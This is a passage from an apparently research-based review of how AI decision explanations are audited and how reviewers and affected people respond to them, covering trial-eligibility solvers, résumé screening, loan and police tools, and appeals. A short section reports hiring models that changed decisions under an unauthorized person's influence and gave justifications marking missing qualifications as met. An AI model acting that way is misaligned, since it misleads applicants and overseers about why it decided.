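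One published example shows why the assumptions matter. The trial is for people with symptoms of sleep apnoea, and the patient is a ten-year-old boy who snores, stops breathing at night and falls asleep in class. VERDICT found him eligible, which matched the reference verdict, but listed his medication history, other illnesses and several further points for a doctor to confirm. A system that only prompted a language model rejected him because he was ten, although the criteria didn't mention age.

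The designers also tested whether the stated conditions decided the outcome. They took patients whom a system had rejected and had a language model edit each record to remove the stated reasons for rejection. Another model discarded edits that were incoherent or introduced new problems. The original system then judged the edited record. Systems that relied on a language model to decide changed their verdict in 26.6 to 65.0 per cent of cases, while VERDICT did so in 84.3 per cent.

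VERDICT's lead is less certain than it appears from these figures. A clinician checked a sample of the edits and accepted only 7 of the 15 made for VERDICT. Adjusting for such errors gives an estimate of 80.9 per cent for VERDICT, with a plausible range of 56 to 95, and 72.7 per cent for the best competitor, with a range of 65 to 82. The competitor's range lies entirely within VERDICT's.

An unchanged verdict also doesn't prove that the stated reason was unfaithful, because other grounds may have counted against the patient, as in the housing case. The published rate doesn't separate unfaithful reasons from incomplete ones, so it is a good measure of whether a patient could rely on the stated reasons but doesn't help much in deciding what to fix.

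The advantage of using a solver is clearer for consistency. The researchers gave language-model systems an explicit policy for missing information and checked how often their decisions followed it. The decisions did so in 65 to 68 per cent of cases when the policy was in the prompt, and in only 71 to 81 per cent even after software had applied the policy to each missing item. VERDICT applies the policy identically each time, provided that the language model has read the record and the criteria correctly.

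That condition can fail, since a system that misreads a record will reason rigorously from a false fact. The designers traced 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official verdicts in one data set. Ten came from misreading the text, and 31 from filling in missing information differently from the people who set the official verdicts. An auditor can find such errors because VERDICT links each condition it records to its source. The patient records in these tests were synthetic and tidier than a real hospital's, so misreadings could be more common in practice.

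### Checking the findings behind the reasons

The findings that a system reports about a person need a separate test. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tests such findings in hiring. The researchers wrote a basic résumé for each of 14 jobs, containing all the required qualifications, and made versions with one to three of these removed. They asked four language models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made the changes themselves.

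All four models reliably noticed when a résumé gained a desirable extra qualification, but were much less reliable at noticing when it lost a required one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 per cent of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26 per cent. A model that misses a removal may give a complete and orderly justification based on a qualification the candidate doesn't have.

For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications from the résumé lowered the average score MiniMax-M3 gave the candidate from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. An auditor who looked only at the shortlist would see no effect and could miss the error. If the model marks each qualification separately, the auditor can find the error by comparing those marks with the résumé.

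Roy and colleagues also compared the models' assessments before and after an unauthorized person tried to influence the decision. In 93 cases the decision changed as that person wanted, and all 93 had a new problem in the justification, such as a missing qualification marked as met. This is partly a result of the design, because the résumé and the hiring rule hadn't changed, so a new decision would usually need a false finding or a conclusion that didn't follow. In 2,098 cases the decision stayed the same, but 8 of these also had new problems in their justifications, which checking only for changed decisions would have missed.

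Roy and colleagues measured whether each assessment agreed with the résumé and with the permissions in force, not whether it reflected the model's internal reasons. Permissions matter because an employer may allow a manager to waive a requirement. A candidate can then reach the shortlist either because they met the requirement or because a manager waived it. If the record marks a waived qualification as "met", a later reviewer can't tell whether someone made an exception or the system made a mistake.

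### Asking for every ground and testing the consequences

For each refusal in a sample, an auditor can ask the organisation to list every ground that would have been enough by itself to justify refusal. Each ground should come with the facts it depends on, the source of those facts, and any assumption or waiver. If the rules run as a program, the program should produce this list. Otherwise, the auditor can ask a second person or model to work through the policy independently, then compare the results.

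The auditor can then test what would happen if the applicant acted on the letter, by changing the facts it cites, running the decision again, and counting how many refusals remain. Where the system stores facts in separate fields, editing those fields is safer than having a language model rewrite a file, as the clinician's check of VERDICT's edits showed. If a refusal remains, the auditor can check the list of grounds for one that the letter left out, which would explain the result. If there isn't one, either the cited facts had no effect or the list itself is incomplete.

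A bank could pass this test by citing everything in the file, because the cited facts would relate to every reason. The auditor should therefore also count how many of the cited facts belong to a real ground. Padding can also happen without bad intent. When the small models in Arunkumar's study had to name every rule, they cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the eleven models a smaller share of those facts was relevant. An applicant who receives a list padded with irrelevant facts may spend months trying to change them.

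A letter can cite the right facts without saying what to change them to. Arunkumar tested this on explanations that thirteen models wrote to applicants, extracting the changes each explanation proposed and rerunning the decision with exactly those changes. Depending on the model, changing the cited facts in some way could have reversed the refusal in 37 to 95 per cent of cases, but the advice as written did so in only 8 to 56 per cent. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the software had extracted the proposed changes, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap is large enough that an auditor should test both the advice as written and the facts it cites.

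Some applicants cannot become eligible whatever they change. Among refusals with several reasons in Arunkumar's three benefit systems, facts the applicant could not change, such as citizenship or a permanent bar, were enough to guarantee refusal in 45 per cent of cases for food assistance, 70 per cent for student aid and 86 per cent for public housing, again counting every combination of facts equally. These applicants can dispute a fact or challenge the rule, but reapplying after fixing another problem would be pointless. A usable letter would include this information, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

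## Experiments with people who review AI decisions

Many organisations have an employee confirm or overrule an AI system's output before it takes effect. A loan officer who reads the system's reasons for a refusal may notice that the income figure is out of date, or may find the reasons so convincing that she never checks the figure. Experiments with reviewers can show which is more likely.

Auditors were among the earliest reviewers studied. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system for auditing tasks, along with three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps the program took, a justification gives the reasoning behind a step, and a strategy explanation describes the program's overall approach. Explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable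 to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Such justifications supply the knowledge behind a rule, which Swartout found missing from the digitalis program.

Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But in those fields it is also hard to tell whether greater acceptance is good. Ye and Johnson measured how far the auditors came to accept the conclusions, so a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion would have counted as a success.

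*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006) describes a larger experiment that leaves the same question open. In it, 146 insolvency professionals used a working advisory system on a complex case. They were more likely to follow its recommendations when it offered explanations. Among the more senior professionals, those who read more of the explanations that came after a recommendation also followed it more. The participants chose which explanations to open, so this may partly reflect who wanted to read them. Following a recommendation more often is also an improvement only if the recommendation is right.

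### Acceptance and calibrated reliance

Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80. She can only approve or refuse each one, so whenever she overrules wrong advice she makes the right decision. She accepts 70 per cent of the advice when the model gives no reasons and 90 per cent when it does. In both cases, she is no better than chance at spotting wrong advice.

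| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice overruled, out of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 62 | 74 |

With the reasons, the reviewer accepts more of the AI's decisions and is more accurate overall, but she catches only a third as many errors. If she accepted everything, she would make 80 correct decisions, but the bank would gain nothing from her review.

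Over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, rises here from 70 to 90 per cent, while under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Reliance is calibrated only when both are low, and researchers can measure this only if they know which advice was wrong.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured calibrated reliance through people's decisions. Explanations and other interventions improved calibrated reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the results may not apply to experienced staff. Raees and Papangelis warn against measuring trust in place of reliance, because a reviewer may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust it highly just because it agrees with her.

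### Arguments shown as diagrams

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested whether a diagram of the reasons for an answer helps people catch errors. They gave the language model GPT-5.4 a puzzle and an answer, and had it write an argument map that links premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion by support or objection. The map only displays reasons for an existing answer, unlike the argument graphs that compute a decision.

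Participants saw the map in one of two forms. The graph version reduced each statement to a few key words in a box, showed the full text when the reader pointed at the box, and let people open and close branches. The text version gave the same statements as an ordinary written answer, with headings and bullet points.

The 204 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw one version and worked on one type of puzzle. The verbal puzzles included working out from a schedule when someone could have visited a park and keeping track of objects as people swapped them. In the visual puzzles, participants had to identify the missing figure in a grid of patterns. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the reasons and then answered again. In five of the puzzles, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

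The table shows how the graph version changed the results compared with the text version, in percentage points.

| Measure | All verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 14 lower | 20 lower | No significant change |
| Wrong answers corrected | 13 higher | 18 higher | 23 lower |
| Right answers rejected | No significant change | No significant change | 19 higher |

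Wang and colleagues call the first measure over-trust and the last under-trust. Both count people's choices rather than measure their attitudes, so they correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance.

The improvement on hard verbal puzzles is large. Each participant saw four with a wrong answer, and the graph led them to follow almost one fewer of those answers on average. Wang and colleagues found no benefit on easy verbal puzzles, but each participant saw only one with a wrong answer, so this is weak evidence that graphs don't help there.

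The graph may also have made people more suspicious of correct answers. Judging by the published figures, participants rejected about 4 percentage points more of the correct answers to the hard verbal puzzles, though this could be due to chance. If the increase is real, the graph's usefulness depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. The answers to these puzzles were wrong 40 per cent of the time, so extra suspicion was mostly worthwhile. If a bank's model were wrong in only 50 cases out of 1,000, the same effects would lead reviewers to catch about 10 more errors but reject about 36 more correct recommendations.

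The visual puzzles probably went badly because they contained a different kind of error. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 maps that argued for wrong answers. In the verbal puzzles, the most prominent fault was a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence, which a diagram of the links can help to expose. In the visual puzzles, the maps often contained false statements about the picture, which can't be detected by studying the links. Similarly, a diagram might help a loan officer see that one default doesn't trigger a rule about two defaults, but she has to open the credit file to find out that the default belongs to someone else.

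Wang and colleagues suggest that the diagram also made flawed reasoning about pictures seem more credible, because people spent 28 seconds per puzzle on it, compared with 37 on the text. However, if the diagram had just been too convincing, people should also have accepted more right answers. They accepted fewer, so confusion seems a better explanation.

People preferred the format they did worse with on both kinds of puzzle, so an organisation that chose a format by asking its reviewers which they liked would have picked the wrong one each time. On verbal puzzles, they rated the graph as less satisfying, less usable and more demanding than the text. On visual puzzles, they rated it as more satisfying, engaging and helpful, but still more demanding. One participant who worked on verbal puzzles complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". That difficulty may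 be unpleasant, but it is also how a reviewer notices a fault.

On verbal puzzles, the graph mainly helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Across both types of puzzle, it also made these people more likely to reject right answers, so part of its effect was to make them more sceptical of answers in general.

#### What the comparison isolates

Wang and colleagues produced the text version from the same argument map as the graph. They instructed the model to use headings for the main conclusions and bullet points for the premises, and to introduce objections with words such as "however". Both groups therefore received an organised argument with its conclusions, premises and objections marked. The experiment tests the effect of presenting that argument as an interactive diagram with key words and colours. It can't show whether organising the reasons as an argument helped.

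All the reasons were also post-hoc rationalisations by design, because the model received each answer before writing an argument for it. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people can use stated reasons to check an answer, however the answer was produced. But a complete argument for a wrong answer to a logic puzzle must contain a false premise or a bad step, so participants had an error to find. By contrast, the reasons for a refusal may not show that the defaults belong to someone else.

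### Claims matched to evidence

A reviewer can also check reasons against their sources. Software can make this easier by splitting an AI system's answer into separate claims and showing the evidence for each. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 NASA scientists and engineers. They gave the participants drafts of about 300 words to edit, which a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. The participants could question the same model about the papers as they worked.

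Each participant used two interfaces, one per draft. The ordinary interface linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers. PaperTrail listed the claims in each answer, matched them to claims and evidence in the papers, and marked in red any relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted. Participants then rated their trust in the language model on a scale from 1 to 7.

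To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared the words of the finished text with those of the draft, leaving out common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer version).

A participant who changed nothing scored 1, and one whose changes amounted to a quarter of the words scored 0.75.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
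| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, but the small difference in reliance was not. People who trusted the model more changed less of the draft when using the ordinary interface, but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

Some participants probably saw the problems and left them in, as they had only about 20 minutes per draft and the software took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But the reliance score can't be used to tell whether a reviewer was careless or was careful and found little to change. Correcting one false number barely alters the score, while rewriting a sound paragraph in a worse style alters it a lot. Martin-Boyle and colleagues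 didn't assess the quality of the edits, so the study doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people remove unsupported claims.

It is also unclear whether the lower trust was more accurate. PaperTrail can flag a claim because the model got it wrong or because the software failed to extract the matching claim from the paper, and users can't easily tell which. The extraction method recovered 88 per cent of the claims that humans had labelled in one set of biomedical abstracts, and 62 per cent of those that a language model had labelled in another set. Some of the participants' caution may therefore have been a response to the tool's mistakes.

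PaperTrail shows claims and evidence but no warrants, qualifiers or rebuttals, so it covers only part of Toulmin's layout. For a loan refusal, a similar display would link "two recent defaults" to the credit file, but it wouldn't show the officer which rule makes two defaults disqualifying or whether an illness excuses them.

### Officers who already have a view

Reviewers often have an opinion about a case before they read the system's reasons. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied how this affects Dutch police officers. In an online survey, 124 officers imagined helping to cut off suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. Interviews with other officers had established which location would fit an officer's professional instincts, such as a spot near the motorway after a robbery.

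Some recommendations came with a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total, and these are their average ratings of the recommendation's trustworthiness, from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fits officers' instincts | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against officers' instincts | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted a recommendation significantly more if it matched their instincts, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Giving a reason had no significant effect. Reasons may have helped slightly when the recommendation went against instinct, but the difference of 0.25 could be due to chance. Each reason was also only one sentence long, so the experiment provides little information about full arguments with evidence and objections.

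Selten and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. But it can be reasonable to trust advice more when it matches one's own judgement. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the right one of two locations 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 49 per cent of cases and both wrong in 9 per cent, so when they agree they are right about 84 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Selten and colleagues' scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the officers gave their own judgement too much weight.

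The calculation fails if the officer and the system tend to make the same mistakes. A system that learned from past police records may share officers' biases, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right. Selten and colleagues warn that officers won't correct errors that match their own biased judgement. Counting how often reviewers overrule a system will also miss these errors, because they produce no disagreement. To find them, an auditor has to examine some cases where the reviewer and the system agreed.

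Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, ran a similar experiment with longer explanations and with answers the researchers had designated as correct. Participants chose where to send police patrols, saw a mock AI system's choice, and then made a final decision. They also had investigation notes, which sometimes pointed to a different place. The explanation gave the system's confidence, the percentage contribution of factors such as past crime and weather, and a similar earlier case. One group saw the explanation as text, another as graphics, and a third as both. A fourth group saw no explanation.

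None of the explanation formats improved calibrated reliance among 12 retired Dutch police officers or 180 people with no police experience. The officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But each of the four groups had only about three officers, so one or two enthusiasts could have produced the difference. Among the 180 people with no police experience, the format had no significant effect on trust, although those who saw graphics, with or without text, rated the explanations as more useful.

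Participants combined the two sources poorly. The notes pointed to the correct place in five of the eight rounds, and the AI system did so in four. Someone who always followed the notes would have been right five times, but on average the retired officers were right about four times and the others about three.

The explanations, like the factor list in the loan case, gave participants no rule to apply to the facts, so these results don't show that people were unable to use good reasons. The participants also got no feedback until the end, so they couldn't learn when the system was likely to be wrong. Half of the retired officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. Twelve of the other participants said they followed the AI system when an explanation was hard to understand.

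Some reviewers also object to a system for reasons that better justifications of its individual outputs can't address. One retired officer thought it fundamentally wrong to use AI to predict where to police. Whether his low trust is justified depends on evidence about the system as a whole, as with the patterns in the benefits office's refusals.

### Reasons against the recommendation

Most of the explanations in these experiments argued for the system's output. A structured justification also includes objections, and there is some evidence that these help reviewers who have become too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and people without medical training answered science questions. For each of 30 cases, participants made their own decision, saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence, decided again,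 learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the system.

When doctors had first reached a different diagnosis from the system's, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The simulated system made errors at random, so a run of correct answers gave doctors no reason to think the next one was more likely to be correct.

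Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the reasons according to each person's trust in the system. People with low trust saw an argument for the system's answer, while people with high trust saw an argument that it might be wrong. Across the two tasks, this reduced over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 20 per cent. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit of showing opposing arguments may come from slowing people down.

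This is limited support for including objections in a justification. A bank can't easily copy the method, because it relied on participants reporting their trust after every case, and the researchers couldn't reliably infer that trust from behaviour alone. Doctors in the experiment also found out immediately whether the system was right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and usually never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid.

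### Whether the argument structure itself helps

There is little direct evidence on structure. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Rubin and Benbasat on systems that give advice based on predictions. The study organised the justification for the advice into Toulmin's data, warrants, backing and rebuttals, and found that different parts strengthened different beliefs that trust depends on. Gregor and Benbasat had broadly predicted this years earlier. But a reviewer who trusts a system more is not necessarily better at overruling it, as the doctors' experience shows.

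Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite a short 2025 paper on medical question answering, in which Molinet, Cabrio and Villata extracted the arguments from explanations and looked for structural faults, such as missing premises or inconsistent links of support and attack. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the paper found that people benefit when explanations take the form of arguments instead of free text. This is closer to the right comparison, but the benefit could be better understanding or greater satisfaction, without more errors caught. In *Graphionale*, people were least satisfied with the format that helped them most.

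The experiments differ so much in what they measured that their results can't simply be added up.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Main outcomes | Did it count wrong advice accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Johnson | 20 auditors | Acceptance of the system's conclusions | No |
| *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* | 146 insolvency professionals | Following recommendations | No |
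| Wang and colleagues | 204 people recruited online | Wrong answers followed or corrected, right answers rejected | Yes |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 researchers | Trust, and how much of a draft they changed | No |
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | Trust, and following recommendations | No |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers and 180 others | Trust, and following correct but not incorrect recommendations | Yes, but the researchers designated the correct answers |
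| Srinivasan and Thomason | Doctors and people without medical training | Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected | Yes |

None of the experiments in the table compares an organised argument with unorganised prose of the same content. To do that, researchers could show one group of reviewers the reasons for a set of loan decisions in ordinary paragraphs, and show a second group the same reasons with the claim, facts, rule and objections labelled. Both versions would be about the same length. A third group could see the labelled version as a diagram, which would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the drawing.

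The researchers would also need to plant several kinds of error, because *Graphionale* suggests that a format can help with one kind but not another. One file might include someone else's default, another might apply the rule wrongly, and a third might omit the illness exception. Labels seem most likely to help with the last two, since an officer can compare the stated rule with the policy and see that the space for objections is empty. But labels might make the first error harder to notice if their tidy layout discourages her from opening the credit file.

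The AI's decisions should be correct in most of the cases, as on an ordinary working day, so that the experiment also captures the harm of rejecting good advice. A bank could run a version of this test on its own staff by adding altered files to their normal work and removing those files before any decision reached a customer. The bank would then know how many planted errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from how often they agree with the system or how much they like its explanations.

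## Experiments with people affected by AI decisions

A loan officer uses the reasons for a refusal to decide whether to confirm it, while the applicant uses them to decide whether to accept it. If the letter cites two defaults, she might realise that the bank has mixed her up with someone else, or she might find the letter so final that she never checks. *Conceptualising Contestability* analyses submissions from organisations such as Microsoft, and a number of these describe an explanation as a necessary step because people need one to judge whether and on what grounds to contest a decision. Experiments have mostly measured trust rather than whether people challenge decisions. Two that came closer to measuring challenges found that explanations made people less inclined to resist.

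### Advice not to file a police report

The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think a web shop or seller has defrauded them. It advises them whether to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with a mock version of the tool, with 717 and 1,005 participants. Participants went through the reporting process, received a recommendation, and then chose whether to file. Filing against the advice is a way of rejecting the system's conclusion, although it is not an appeal.

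The first experiment compared three types of explanation. A procedural explanation described how the algorithm reached its recommendation, a rationale gave the grounds for this particular recommendation, and a combined explanation did both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

It is less clear which explanation worked best. In Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, Nieuwenhuizen describes a substantial effect for the rationale and only a small one for the procedural explanation. The published article stresses that explanations help in any form, and suggests that people may simply respond to a government's effort to explain itself. The second experiment added instructions on what else a person could do to get the result they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, an earlier summary of both experiments, reports that this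 had a limited but real effect on trust.

The university's article also reports that, under the real tool's old texts, 72 per cent of the people advised not to report a crime filed a report anyway. In the experiment, 9.4 per cent did so after reading a rationale. This difference can't be credited to the rationale, because the first group were real users, many of whom presumably thought they had lost money, while the second were survey participants using a mock tool. Measuring the rationale's effect would require the share of participants in the same experiment who filed a report without any explanation. The police nevertheless had Nieuwenhuizen rewrite all the tool's advice against reporting, and she said that the following months would show whether the effect held in practice.

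Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues showed every participant in a given experiment the same recommendation, so they didn't vary whether it was correct. If the tool wrongly labels a shop trustworthy, and a fraud victim believes this and doesn't file a report, the police lose a report they should have had, but the experiment would count her as having followed the advice.

### An unfavourable court ruling

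Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring contestation. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the assistance of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, gives these average ratings on seven-point scales:

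| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes for such a small intervention, although people who had an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. Participants were also only imagining the situation. A real appeal takes money and months, and someone who has actually lost has more reason to be angry.

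A general account of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and an account of the recommendation in the person's own case lowered it by 0.93. Most of the drop therefore didn't depend on any reason for the ruling itself. People may have reasonably inferred from the general account that the system is reliable, but that inference would discourage everyone who lost from appealing, including those the court had wronged.

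Huang and Grote point out another difficulty, which affects AI-assisted rulings and all other decisions where a person has the final say. To contest such a decision, the affected person needs to know how the decision-maker used the model's recommendation. A judge might have adopted it without much thought or reached the same result independently. Based on the press release's description, the losing party would not be able to learn which had happened from either explanation in the Dublin experiment.

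### Which appeals disappear

The press release does not describe any variation in whether the ruling was right. All participants imagined losing, and nothing indicated that some of them should have won. A fall in the intention to appeal could therefore mean fewer unfounded appeals or fewer justified ones.

Suppose courts rule against 100 people and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without an explanation, 60 people appeal, 12 of the 20 with wrong rulings and 48 of the 80 with correct ones. With an explanation, only 45 appeal. The table shows three ways to arrive at 45.

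| | No explanation | Explanation helps people judge their case | Explanation discourages everyone equally | Explanation makes errors look convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | 48 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | 12 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Total appeals | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong rulings that nobody appeals | 8 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

In the first of the three cases, explanations keep 18 people from bringing a hopeless appeal and prompt three more to bring a justified one. In the last, more than twice as many wrong rulings stand as before. An experiment that recorded only the total number of appeals would give the same result in all three cases, and the Dutch experiments have this limitation.

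A fairly simple remedy would be to give participants the facts of their own case, and to give some of them a ruling that those facts contradict. The experimenters could then count appeals against correct and incorrect rulings separately, as the better experiments with reviewers do for correct and incorrect advice.

### Fair acceptance or pacification

On a generous reading of the results, explanations lead people to accept decisions for good reasons. Someone who loses under a careful procedure has less cause to appeal than someone who loses under a careless one, and an explanation helps her tell which kind she had. Marius Claudy, one of the Dublin researchers, argues that explanations show that the court respects people's need to understand decisions about them. In the team's analysis, perceived respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. If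 participants rated respect rather than being assigned different levels of it, this is weaker evidence than the averages, because people who already trusted the court more might also have felt more respected.

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap shrank if the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed human judges reached more accurate outcomes and considered cases more thoroughly. If so, people care about getting the right result, and they take an explanation as a sign that the result is right.

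The less generous reading is that explanations pacify people, as Babic and colleagues warned in their phrase about an opiate. The main evidence for it is how little the content of an explanation seems to matter. In the Dutch experiments any explanation increased trust, and in Dublin a general description of the AI did most of the work. Trust can also spread to things an explanation doesn't cover. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that algorithmic transparency partly increased trust in the human official as well as in the algorithm. (The effects differed between the two situations, so none of these results should be assumed to hold everywhere.)

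A large hiring experiment gives another reason to doubt that people value explanations mainly for catching mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied independently in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

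| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI help | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued appeals about equally whether the system's error rate was 10 or 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, three times as many qualified applicants need an appeal, so job seekers who wanted appeals in order to correct errors should have valued them more at that rate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points as negligible, and the change in the value of an appeal was within even a stricter limit of 3 points. The value of explanations followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that applicants probably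 value procedure partly for its own sake.

This result doesn't prove that explanations and appeals pacify people. The descriptions promised a "meaningful explanation" without giving one and omitted how often a re-review succeeds, so participants may have assumed that it rarely does. Participants were also choosing a system in advance, not reacting to a rejection. But the result does mean that applicants' approval wouldn't reveal whether an employer's explanations and appeals correct very little.

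On the whole, these experiments tend to support the second reading, or at least the view that people aren't using the reasons to test the decision. They can't detect one benefit of explanations, because they show everyone a fixed decision. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, in which she finds that public organisations often improve their algorithms because they have to account for them. Reasons could then improve decisions even if they also made people less likely to challenge those decisions.

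### When people do challenge a decision

Far fewer researchers have examined whether giving people reasons improves the challenges they make. Leofante and colleagues noted in 2024 that few researchers had studied how explanations could support contestation in practice. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Yurrita similarly criticized studies that measure how explanations affect perceived fairness without considering the right to contest. Even experiments that include that right may measure only perceptions. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes a loan experiment in which explanations and the chance to contest both changed how fair the decision seemed, while human oversight made little difference.

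Studies of affected people are no more common where the stakes are high. In its review of British justice, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) identified no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the person whose matter went through it. Evaluators had asked the staff who operate the systems, and had relied on their own estimates of time saved.

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports real outcomes from a computer science course where a language model graded students' work. Students lodged 185 appeals against the grades on about 850 papers, and 137 of the appeals (74 per cent) changed the grade. Some students made specific, checkable objections, for example that partly correct answers had received zero marks or that the grader had confused the syntax of C++ and Java.

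All the students received reasons, so there is no comparison group without them. The appeals' success rate is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect well-chosen appeals, a poor grader or a lenient review, and language models also helped with the review. It also doesn't cover the more than 600 papers that drew no appeal. If the grader made similar mistakes on those, students who didn't notice or didn't bother to appeal kept the wrong grade.

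People also challenge decisions on grounds that the reasons they receive don't cover. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* reports a large online experiment on decisions to remove social media content. None of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision, the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. The reasons for removing one post offer little help with a complaint about inconsistency, because they don't show how the system treated other posts.

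Many people never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a removal and 245 of whom had not. Some of the 245 said they didn't know how to appeal or expected no response. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of people seeking public services in the United States and India, found that they needed an explanation of a denial but often couldn't act on it, for example because they were afraid to contest the decision or had no access to legal knowledge. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classes an appeal process as a failure if its standards are unrealistic or it offers no remedy.

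Outside the laboratory, a person's failure to object is therefore poor evidence that they accept the decision. A bank could test its refusal letters by sending applicants one of two versions at random, then having reviewers re-examine a sample of the refusals, including those nobody contested. The reviewers wouldn't know which version each applicant had received. The bank would learn how many wrong refusals each version helped uncover, and whether the applicants' objections identified the actual mistake.

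### How much argument the explanations contained

Very few of these explanations resemble a structured justification. The Dublin groups learned how the AI works or how it reached a recommendation, and the job seekers saw only the words "meaningful explanation". The Dutch rationales come closest because they include reasons for advising against a report, such as that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy or that the person hasn't waited long enough to file.

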